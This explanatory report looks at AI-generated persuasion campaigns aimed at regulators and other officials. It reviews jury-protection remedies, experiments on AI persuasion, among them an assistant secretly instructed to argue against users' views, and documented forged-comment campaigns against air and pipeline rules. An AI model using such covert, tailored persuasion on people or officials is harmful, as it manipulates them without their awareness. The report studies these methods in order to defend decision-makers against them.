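# Protecting institutional decision-makers from AI-generated persuasion campaigns

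## What are persuasion campaigns aimed at decision-makers, and why look to juries?

A targeted persuasion campaign is an organised effort, open or covert, to change the decision of specific, identified people. The targets here are institutional decision-makers, meaning people or panels with formal authority to decide for an institution, such as a regulator, a company board, a judge or an expert evaluator appointed by an agency. Interested parties have always lobbied such people. AI has made this work cheaper because one system can write letters, imitate voices and hold conversations, tailoring each to its recipient. Synthetic persuasion is persuasive text, speech, images or conversation that an AI system produces.

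Suppose that a five-member agency panel has 60 days to decide whether a company may release a new AI model. The members read a technical file, take briefings from their staff and keep a public record, or docket, to which anyone may send comments. An investor who profits if the model goes on sale wants three votes. (The sponsor could as easily be a competitor who wants the model blocked.)

### Four routes to one panel

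The investor can use an AI system to approach the panel's members directly. The system reads each member's speeches and past votes, then writes five different letters or carries on five different conversations. The engineer gets test results, and the former consumer advocate gets stories about people the model could help. Schneier on Security's *AI and Political Lobbying* describes a similar approach to legislatures, in which an AI system identifies the key legislators, looks for the weakest points in the policymaking process and targets them with direct messages and public relations campaigns.

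A second method is to simulate public opinion by having comments filed in the docket, which the investor can also do. Steven Balla and colleagues distinguish several practices that are often confused, in a report summarised by The Living Library's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*. In a mass comment campaign, an organisation arranges for large numbers of identical or nearly identical submissions, and every signatory may be real and sincere. A malattributed comment carries the name of someone who never sent it. A computer-generated comment is written by software. One submission can be all of these at once, and AI makes the combination harder to spot because ten thousand comments no longer need to share their wording. Futurism reports that Southern California's air-quality board received a flood of AI-assisted comments before a vote.

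Impersonation is the third route. A member gets a call in a former colleague's voice, or an email that seems to come from a professor she trusts. Even a weak argument can persuade her, because she is relying mostly on her trust in the person being impersonated.

The fourth route bypasses the panel's members. The investor puts papers, data and commentary where the panel's staff, or an AI tool that summarises the docket, will find them. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which claims of professional authority, institutional affiliation and repeated pressure all affected an AI system's decisions. A plausible opinion from a clinician could pull the AI away from a correct decision even when the researchers had invented the opinion. A tool that briefs regulators may behave differently, but it would be unwise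 to assume so.

A defence against one route of persuasion can be useless against another. A member who opens a letter knows that somebody wrote to her and can discount it. But she may not know that the public outcry in the docket is false, and she has little reason to doubt a briefing from her own staff.

### Where advocacy ends

Much of what the investor might do is ordinary politics, and some of it would help the panel, because the investor may know things about the model that nobody else has submitted. Using AI does not by itself change that. A letter drafted by an AI system is still advocacy if the investor signs it and it is in the docket for rivals to answer.

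Researchers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion by whether the target understands the influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion, its opposite, uses honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions, or uses emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get past a person's scrutiny.

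These definitions are hard to apply because an agency cannot observe whether a member authentically endorses a belief, so it has to look at the sponsor's conduct. The clearest case is deception, such as an invented test result, a stolen name or a cloned voice. Undisclosed sponsorship is subtler because every statement in the message may be true, but members mistake an interested party for an independent one and give its view more weight than they otherwise would. Private pressure can be harmful even when the sender is honest about the facts and their identity, because opponents cannot answer what they never heard, and the sender may offer or threaten something irrelevant to the question.

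In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered pressure of that last kind. It recalled an earlier case in which a congressman had made clear that money for Washington's subway would stay blocked unless the Secretary of Transportation approved a bridge. The judges in that case had agreed that the approval would be invalid if it rested even in part on the threat. In *Sierra Club*, a senator had met officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to press his views about coal. The court found nothing improper in the meeting because he had kept to the substance of the rule.

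American law leaves campaigners a great deal of room, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. In *Eastern Railroad Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) the U.S. Supreme Court considered a group of railroads that had hired a public relations firm to campaign for laws against truckers. The firm used what the trade called the third-party technique, passing off the railroads' material as the spontaneous views of independent groups. The justices agreed that this fell far short of accepted ethical standards, and still held that antitrust law did not reach it. People who hope for a personal advantage, they reasoned, supply much of the information on which governments act. (The truckers had used the same technique.)

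However, legal protection for persuasion depends on the type of proceeding. In *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the right of petition to agencies and courts, but added that misrepresentations the law condones in politics are not immune in adjudication, where a tribunal decides the rights of particular parties.

Disclosure rules have survived in court where a ban might not. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that made paid lobbyists report who was paying them and how much. The Court read the law as covering direct communication with Congress, including pressure through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign". The justices wrote that members of Congress could not be expected to explore every pressure on them. The decision still has opponents, including the Institute for Free Speech (2025),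 a speech-rights litigation group, which argued in a Supreme Court brief that registration rules burden core political speech and break with an honourable tradition of anonymous advocacy. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) identifies the same protection of anonymous speech as an obstacle to any federal statute on AI-generated political content.

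An American agency therefore has little power to stop the investor from speaking, but it has more power over how its own panel receives and uses what the investor sends. Trial judges have worked under a similar constraint for decades.

### What courts do for jurors

Pretrial publicity is news and other information about a case that reaches potential jurors before the trial. It can include inadmissible evidence, which jurors are not allowed to use. In *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial for a Cleveland doctor because the judge had failed to protect the trial from heavy, hostile coverage. The police and the coroner had told reporters that he refused a lie detector test, and newspapers described clues that never entered the record. The justices observed that keeping evidence out of the courtroom is meaningless once the press has given it to everyone. They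 noted the difficulty of "effacing prejudicial publicity from the minds of the jurors" and wrote that reversing a conviction only relieves the harm, while the cure is to prevent the prejudice from arising.

Judges could not do that by silencing the press. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart*, a 1976 decision that Constitutional Law Reporter (2014) reprints in edited form, the justices struck down an order against reporting a murder suspect's confession, partly because nobody had shown that milder measures would fail. Most of the remedies below come from those two opinions:

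- Change of venue: the court moves the trial to a place where fewer potential jurors have met the information.
- Continuance: the judge postpones the trial so that the effect of the publicity can fade.
- Juror screening (*voir dire*): the court questions potential jurors and removes those with fixed opinions.
- Instruction to disregard: the judge tells jurors to ignore something they have heard and to use only the evidence in court.
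- Sequestration: the court isolates jurors from media and outside contact.
- Limits on participants: the judge restricts what lawyers, police and witnesses may say in public.
- Deliberation: jurors discuss the case and may correct one another.
- New trial: a court throws out the verdict and starts again.

Because these remedies have names and fairly clear procedures, psychologists can test them. They rarely do so on real juries, because researchers have very little access to actual deliberations, as Curley, Munro and Dror (2022) note in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*. The usual substitute is a mock jury, in which research participants decide a simulated case and the researcher can randomly assign who sees the publicity and who gets the remedy. No agency would let a psychologist run a similar experiment by sending forged letters to randomly chosen commissioners.

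The courts' safeguards against pretrial publicity are well studied, but that doesn't mean they work. *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors* (Kerr, 1994) reviewed the research on delay, juror screening, instructions and deliberation, and found that with few exceptions it cast doubt on all of them. It would be a mistake for an agency to copy the courts' list just because it has been around for a long time.

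### Where the comparison breaks

The investor writes to five people by name, not to the general public as a newspaper does, so the closer legal match is jury tampering. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Remmer v. United States* (1954), any private communication with a juror about a pending criminal case counts as prejudicial unless the government can show otherwise, which is a heavy burden. A section of the U.S. Code, *Influencing juror by writing* (2021), makes trying to sway a juror by letter a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. These rules work by forbidding the contact, so they offer little guidance on how to repair a judgement afterwards. Protective measures can also put pressure on the person they are meant to protect. When *Remmer* returned to the Supreme Court in 1956, the Court weighed the original approach to the juror together with the FBI's investigation of it, because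 the juror had sat through the rest of the trial without learning how that investigation ended.

An agency also cannot simply adopt the ban on contact, because officials have a duty to listen. In *Sierra Club*, an environmental group objected to meetings that the EPA had held after its public comment period closed. The D.C. Circuit said that judges work in insulation, but that the legitimacy of unelected rulemakers depends in no small part on their openness to the public. It accepted insulation for agency decisions that resemble a judge's, such as a choice between private parties with competing claims to a valuable privilege. The EPA's own policy on outside contacts similarly sets strict rules for adjudication and emphasizes the written record for rulemaking. By that logic, the hypothetical panel should avoid contact with the investor if it is ruling on one company's application, but may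 be freer to meet people if it is writing a rule for all models.

A written record can also leave some influences hidden. The law in *Sierra Club* barred the EPA from basing its rule on information outside the docket. The judges conceded that undisclosed prodding from the President could still lead the agency to a different outcome than it would otherwise have chosen, that the docket could support that outcome too, and that courts could not police this.

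A regulator may also serve for years, whereas a juror hears only one case, so a sponsor can begin to cultivate her long before any application arrives. She can't be sequestered for that long, and a three-month delay helps only if the sponsor stops writing to her.

Institutional decisions also often have no correct answer to check them against. Someone who writes a mock trial can deliberately make the evidence of guilt strong or weak, but nobody can do the same for the release of a new AI model, where reasonable decision-makers may disagree about how much risk is acceptable even when they agree on the facts. A researcher can show that a campaign changed the votes, but needs a further argument to call the change an error, for instance that the campaign relied on a forged document.

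### Measuring whether a safeguard works

The basic test of a remedy needs three groups. Imagine 300 volunteers who all read the same file on the AI model and then vote on its release. A computer assigns them at random, 100 to a group, so that the groups differ only by chance before the experiment starts. One group reads the file and nothing else, and 40% vote for release. Another also reads a forged letter from a respected scientist, and 60% vote for release. The remaining group reads the forged letter after a warning that someone may try to mislead them, and 45% vote for release. (All these figures are invented.)

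Support was 40% in the unexposed group and 60% in the group that saw only the letter, so the letter alone raised support by 20 percentage points (pp). With the warning, support was 5 pp above the unexposed group, so the warning seems to have removed 15 of the 20 points, or three quarters of the effect. Without the unexposed group, a researcher would know only that the warning lowered support. A fall from 60% to 30% would look like a bigger success, even though the warning would have pushed support below the level expected if people had never seen the letter.

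Results from three groups can still mislead, because the warning may make people doubt everything. To check for this, the researcher adds a fourth group that gets the warning but no forged letter. Here are two ways the experiment could turn out.

| Group | Warning counters the forgery | Warning makes people sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| File only | 40% | 40% |
| File and forged letter | 60% | 60% |
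| File, warning and forged letter | 45% | 45% |
| File and warning | 40% | 25% |
| Effect of the letter on warned people | 5 pp | 20 pp |

The first three rows are identical. In the right-hand column, the letter moves warned people just as far as unwarned ones. The warning has lowered support whether or not people read the letter, and 45% is close to 40% only by coincidence. A panel in that state would also discount an honest letter about a real fault or benefit, which is a serious problem if interested parties supply as much of a government's information as the justices in *Noerr* believed. Researchers can test for this directly by showing some participants a true and relevant message and checking whether the warning makes them discount it too.

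Such a test needs a large sample. With 100 people in each group, the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points at the usual 95% level, so the drop from 60% to 45% would barely stand out from chance. Telling the two columns apart requires comparing one difference with another, which has a margin of about 19 points, too wide to detect a 15-point change reliably. Studying deliberation requires even more participants, because a jury that deliberates together yields a single verdict. A four-group experiment with 100 twelve-person juries in each group would need 4,800 people, and Curley and colleagues mention that it is hard to get even twelve participants into one place at the same time.

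## How persuasive is AI, in experiments and in ordinary use?

Studies of AI persuasion can use far larger samples than jury studies because one system can hold thousands of separate conversations and survey sites can supply participants. One set of experiments had 76,977 participants. In these and the other experiments below, researchers recruited members of the public, mostly British or American adults who were paid to take part, and did not recruit regulators, judges or board members.

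### AI against human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting data. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Software randomly assigned each participant either a person or a leading AI model as a partner, and nobody told participants which they had.

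Another group, the control group, chatted with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic. It serves the same purpose as the unexposed group in the forged-letter example. Its members also chatted because people may change an answer simply after typing to a stranger for 15 minutes.

The researchers gave their human persuaders a lot of help. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 laypeople to find the most persuasive tenth. They also hired competitive debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the proposals and paid them for about eight hours of research. The best performers could win £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations.

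| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

AI therefore moved average agreement by about 13 percentage points. This is not the share of people who changed sides, since many small shifts can produce the same average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

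Most of the debaters tried again after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The AI stopped being more persuasive than them only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed.

The fourth experiment used real money, because answering a survey costs participants nothing. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may tell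 us little about larger donations. The objection is fair, and such decisions may tell us even less about those of a regulator, who has to defend her decisions in public and perhaps in court.

### Why the number of claims matters

AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when it had no length limit, and about 12 when it was held to human length and speed. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much each group changed opinions. After they adjusted for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

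The 89% figure describes averages for whole groups, so it is a poor guide to how any one reader will respond. The researchers also did not directly assign persuaders a number of claims to make. Their best causal evidence comes from restricting the length and speed of the AI's output, which changed more than the number of claims.

A longer list of claims may persuade more people because each claim adds a little, because the list is more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular reader, or because people treat its length as a sign that the case is strong. The data can't separate these explanations. The difference matters for training officials, who could perhaps learn to ignore length but should still respond to a good argument they hadn't heard before.

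The participants were very poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Their feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims (R² = 0.75).

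Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It substantially changed belief in both directions, and people rated the version that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. The truth had some advantage, because arguing against the theory produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the increase in belief caused by the version that promoted it.

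The models' falsehoods look more like a by-product of producing so many claims than the cause of the persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the study with 76,977 participants, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told one model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims than the same model with an ordinary instruction to use facts, but was no more persuasive. The researchers also found that asking a model for facts could make it less accurate. With one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. If falsehoods are a by-product, the investor in the earlier example could remove every false statement and probably lose little influence. An agency that catches every false statement will still face a very persuasive file, although much of what remains may be evidence it should want.

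### What personalisation adds

The investor planned to write a different letter to each of the panel's five members. In the *Levers* experiments, this kind of personalisation added only 0.43 pp on average, and no method added more than 1 pp in any experiment. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the participant's own explanation of it. They trained others on that information plus nine demographic and political details, such as age and party.

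Other changes had much larger effects. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Adding a second model, trained to pick the reply likely to persuade best from at least twelve drafts, raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. A sponsor could do the same without an AI company's permission.

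Other evidence on personalisation is mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 900-person experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given personal information, had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without that information. Because both the persuader and the information differed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of personalisation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one of two experiments. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so a sponsor with an inaccurate profile of a commissioner might do better to send her a generic letter.

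A public official may still be a better target for tailoring than a survey participant. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that most studies tailor messages to opinions or demographics. Some researchers recommend richer information, such as personality or moral values. A commissioner leaves years of speeches, votes and written reasons. If these show that she distrusts a particular safety test, the investor can send her results from a different one. The *Levers* experiments gave the models nothing comparable, so the small average effect of tailoring they found is weak evidence that it would fail on her.

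### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks.

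One group used an ordinary assistant. A second used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. It could add only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. The third group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

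The researchers measured opinion in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

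*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the gap. People have to receive a message before they can accept it, and most experiments guarantee that they receive it. In the covert group, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

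Even among people who received the covert argument because of their assignment, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is a weak argument. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. A pushier assistant might have persuaded more people, but users rated even this restrained one as more biased than the ordinary assistant and were less willing to keep using it.

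Real campaigns have run into the same problem. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used AI to text voters and got replies from only 1.7% of them. He concludes that experiments test persuasion in an unusually easy setting, which seems right for voters.

### Does the bottleneck protect an official?

A commissioner on the five-member panel can't ignore the docket the way a voter can ignore a campaign's text messages. Her job is to read about the AI model, and if the panel is writing a general rule, she may also have a duty to hear from interested parties. She already gives the subject the attention that the covert chatbot failed to get in eight weeks. Her situation is closer to the open conversation, in which the subject is fixed and the other side has room to make its case.

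She also knows that the investor wants something. That may help, but similar awareness didn't prevent persuasion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. People who had the open conversation were far more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, but that conversation still moved people ten times as much as the covert one did.

Her contact with the investor may take a less persuasive form than a live chat. In the *Levers* experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message written by the same AI model. Those figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 pp, so a letter keeps much of the effect. A long exchange of emails would be closer to a conversation. In a face-to-face meeting, a human lobbyist has to do the talking, and AI can help mainly with preparation. The debaters gained only a little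 from coaching, which suggests that this help might not add much, at least for people who already argue well.

If an agency receives ten thousand comments, the panel's members won't read them all, and staff or software will decide what they see. This protects members from most of the individual comments but makes any summary they read more important. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results with or without an AI-generated summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy support closer to its position.

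The cost of reaching people limits mass campaigns but hardly matters when there are five targets. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. Savings on that scale could matter to a national campaign, but an investor with millions at stake would pay a thousand times as much to persuade one commissioner.

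So the bottleneck protects an official much less than it protects a voter. If she is safer, it is because she is less likely to accept what she receives. She may know the subject, have staff to check claims, and read replies from the investor's rivals, whereas the participants who talked to AI for 14 minutes had no staff and heard only one side.

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was modestly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue beforehand (5.4 percentage points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). These figures measure only AI's advantage over people, so they don't show how much AI changed the views of well-informed participants in total. They also compare members of the public with one another, so they are a poor guide to how experts, such as an engineer who has spent twenty years testing software, would respond.

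### From an opinion to a vote

An official's opinion matters to the investor only if it changes what the official does. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses after a conversation with AI. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with neutral conversations.

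The versions of AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The two effects had a correlation of 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it produced the fewest additional signatures of the eight strategies. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act produced more signatures, as did leading them through a series of small commitments.

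With only 15 data points in one comparison and eight in the other, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The strategies in the second experiment also had fairly similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 pp, so there was little variation to predict. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a 13-point shift in opinion as a forecast of votes. A commissioner's vote also differs from a signature because she may have to give reasons for it, and facts could matter more to someone who must write a decision that survives a challenge.

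Opinions moved mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Nobody has tested whether officials respond in the same way, but if they do, the investor could gain most by urging the member who already favours release to call an early vote or win over a colleague.

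## Which campaigns aimed at officials have been documented?

In the cases below, investigators often found signs of deception, but they could rarely determine how much AI contributed, and they haven't shown that any campaign changed a decision. Reporters and prosecutors usually learn about a campaign from a complaint or a public records request, often months after the vote. They then have to work out whether the sponsor used AI, whether the messages deceived anyone, and, without a control group, whether the officials would otherwise have decided differently.

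| Case | Use of AI | Deception | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails against heater rules, Southern California, 2025 | Unproved; the software company denies it | Three people denied any knowledge of emails in their names | Disputed; the board rejected the rules 7–5 |
| Emails against air rules, San Francisco Bay Area, 2025 | Unclear; the platform advertises AI | At least ten people had not agreed to emails in their names | Unproved; staff later recommended a delay |
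| Emails for a gas pipeline, North Carolina, 2025 | Unclear; the platform advertises AI | Constituents told two commissioners they had sent nothing | May have backfired |
| Comments on net neutrality, United States, 2017 | Ordinary automation, before generative AI | About 18 million fake comments | Unproved |
| Chinese company's profiles of members of Congress, 2025 | Leaked documents describe an AI system | No known message to an American official | None known |
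| Impersonation of senior US officials, since 2023 | The FBI reports AI-generated voices | Established | None known |
| Comments on a data centre's permit, New Mexico, 2026 | None reported | Residents and officials say others used their names | Permit still pending in October 2026 |

### Twenty thousand emails about heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules meant to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* explains that the rules would have set manufacturers a target of 30% electric sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, with a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance sold, but would not have banned gas heaters. The district expected the rules to save about 2,500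 lives. In June 2025 its board rejected them 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

Before the vote, the district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, GovTech's reprint of a Los Angeles Times story, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that sells advocacy campaign software advertised as AI-powered. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

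The district's staff wrote to 172 people whose names were on the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a comment and three knew nothing about it. Because the other 167 never answered, the replies alone are compatible with anything from 2% of the sample being forged (only those three) to 99% (everyone except the two who confirmed). The five may also be unrepresentative, since someone who has just discovered a forged letter may be more likely to reply than someone who clicked a button and forgot. If all 172 had answered, the margin of error would have been less than 8 percentage points.

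Staff also noticed that one email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written, and that several messages apparently from different people shared a single CiviClick address. A shared address means the agency can't check a message simply by writing back to the sender, but it doesn't prove forgery, because a platform can send mail for people who have agreed to it. CiviClick may not have acted alone. Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, a searchable database of the comments, lists a second political firm, Swing Strategies, among the main bulk submitters.

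CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign but confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. A campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly sceptical of the denial. The district's staff found the emails' language patterns and metadata suspect, but Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that they did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails. The Times reporters wrote that it was not clear how the campaign had used AI, but GovTech reprinted their story under a headline saying that AI-generated comments had swayed the decision, and Futurism's headline called the comments AI-assisted.

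### Did the emails decide the vote?

In a sponsored article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, Klink claimed that the platform made "the ultimate difference" and said that the district's staff were not used to getting tens of thousands of emails. People inside the agency also told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board.

A consultant has an obvious reason to say this in a sponsored article, since potential clients may read it. When the Times contacted Klink, he more modestly described the emails as an important part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules. The agency insiders pointed to the unusual number of emails, which gave the board reason to notice them but doesn't show that they changed anyone's vote.

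The board had other reasons to vote no. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the U.S. Attorney in Los Angeles, warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents were worried about costs. The rules also had organised support, and the Sierra Club press release in CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* mentions thousands of comments in favour of them.

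The emails could have changed the outcome of the vote by swaying as few as two members, but neither Takemura nor the Times identifies a member who changed position because of them.

The number of genuine emails also matters. Clevinger told *Campaigns & Elections* that the company had contacted more than half a million people to get its 20,000 messages, or about one message for every 25 people. If that is true, and most of the senders knew what they were sending, the board heard from many real opponents whom a consultant had organised. In that case, the emails could have changed the vote even without the forgeries. To isolate the forgeries' effect, someone would have to find out how many senders had agreed, and then guess what the board would have done with only their emails.

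### The Bay Area and North Carolina

A watchdog group used a public records request to obtain 85 emails that a platform called Speak4 had sent to board members of the Bay Area Air District. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of them (12%) carried the names of people who had not consented, compared with 2% of the sample in Southern California. According to the Sierra Club (2026), the emails went privately to the board members, so the public could not scrutinize them and supporters of the rules could not answer them at the time.

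The Bay Area Council, a business group, organised the campaign. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found lobbying disclosures showing that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council didn't answer her questions about what the money was for. The Chronicle had already reported on the 85 emails by March, so the disclosures don't show that this payment funded them. In spring 2026, the air district's staff recommended that the board delay a rule on gas water heaters by a year, and the council claimed victory. The timing is consistent with the campaign having worked but doesn't prove it.

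In North Carolina, a similar campaign seems to have hurt its sponsor. The energy company Williams wanted the elected commissioners of Forsyth County to support 24 miles of new gas pipeline. The commissioners received hundreds of nearly identical emails, including one from "sexdemon@mocospace.com". When two commissioners replied to some of them, the constituents said they hadn't sent the emails, according to E&E News' *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*.

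The Williams campaign also traces back to CiviClick. Williams maintained that people had sent the emails themselves from a web page where they could check the draft first. However, Carolina Political Review's *A fossil fuel company attempted to fake a grassroots movement* (2025) reports that the company's community relations employee told the county board that the senders had opted in on the basis of supporting energy infrastructure. He didn't confirm that each had agreed to the specific message. This difference may explain many of the denials elsewhere, because a person who once ticked a box in favour of reliable energy could be listed in a company's records as a willing supporter and still truthfully tell a reporter that she never wrote to anyone.

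The commissioners discovered the problem because there were only seven of them, the emails looked alike, and two commissioners replied. A campaign with more varied wording and a working address for each sender would have been harder to catch. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) has since described apparently fake comments meant to block renewable energy in Ohio.

### California's response

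In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the Southern California emails. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) describes a March letter in which 22 state and local officials asked for an inquiry into both California campaigns. By June, some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI might have generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

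The California legislature acted faster than the prosecutors. State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1159 in February. It passed the Senate 38–0 and the Assembly 74–0 (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. According to *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the law clarifies that only human beings, and not AI systems, can comment when a local government meets.

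GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the bill's text, which excludes AI systems from the terms "person" and "member of the public" in seven state laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. A separate section forbids knowingly using AI to make it look as if a real person had submitted something to an agency. People may still use AI to help with their own comments, provided they don't send far more than an ordinary person would.

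If Clevinger's denial is true, the ban on false representation would not have covered the CiviClick emails, even if every name on them was forged, because ordinary software can put a stranger's name on a form letter. Other laws, such as those against identity theft, might still apply. The act also appears to allow a campaign in which AI writes 20,000 different letters for 20,000 willing people, because each of them sends only one. The section that contains the ban sets no penalty of its own.

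Cabaldon worries about more than forgery. He told Planning Magazine that public comment relies on people making some effort, which shows that they care about an issue, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero. The magazine mentions a British service that takes one person's objection to housing projects and sends it to every project under review. Both the person and the objection are real, but planners who count objections will learn less from the total than they used to.

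### Eighteen million fake comments without generative AI

The largest known forgery of public comments predates tools like ChatGPT. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. It received 22 million comments, and in 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that about 18 million were fake.

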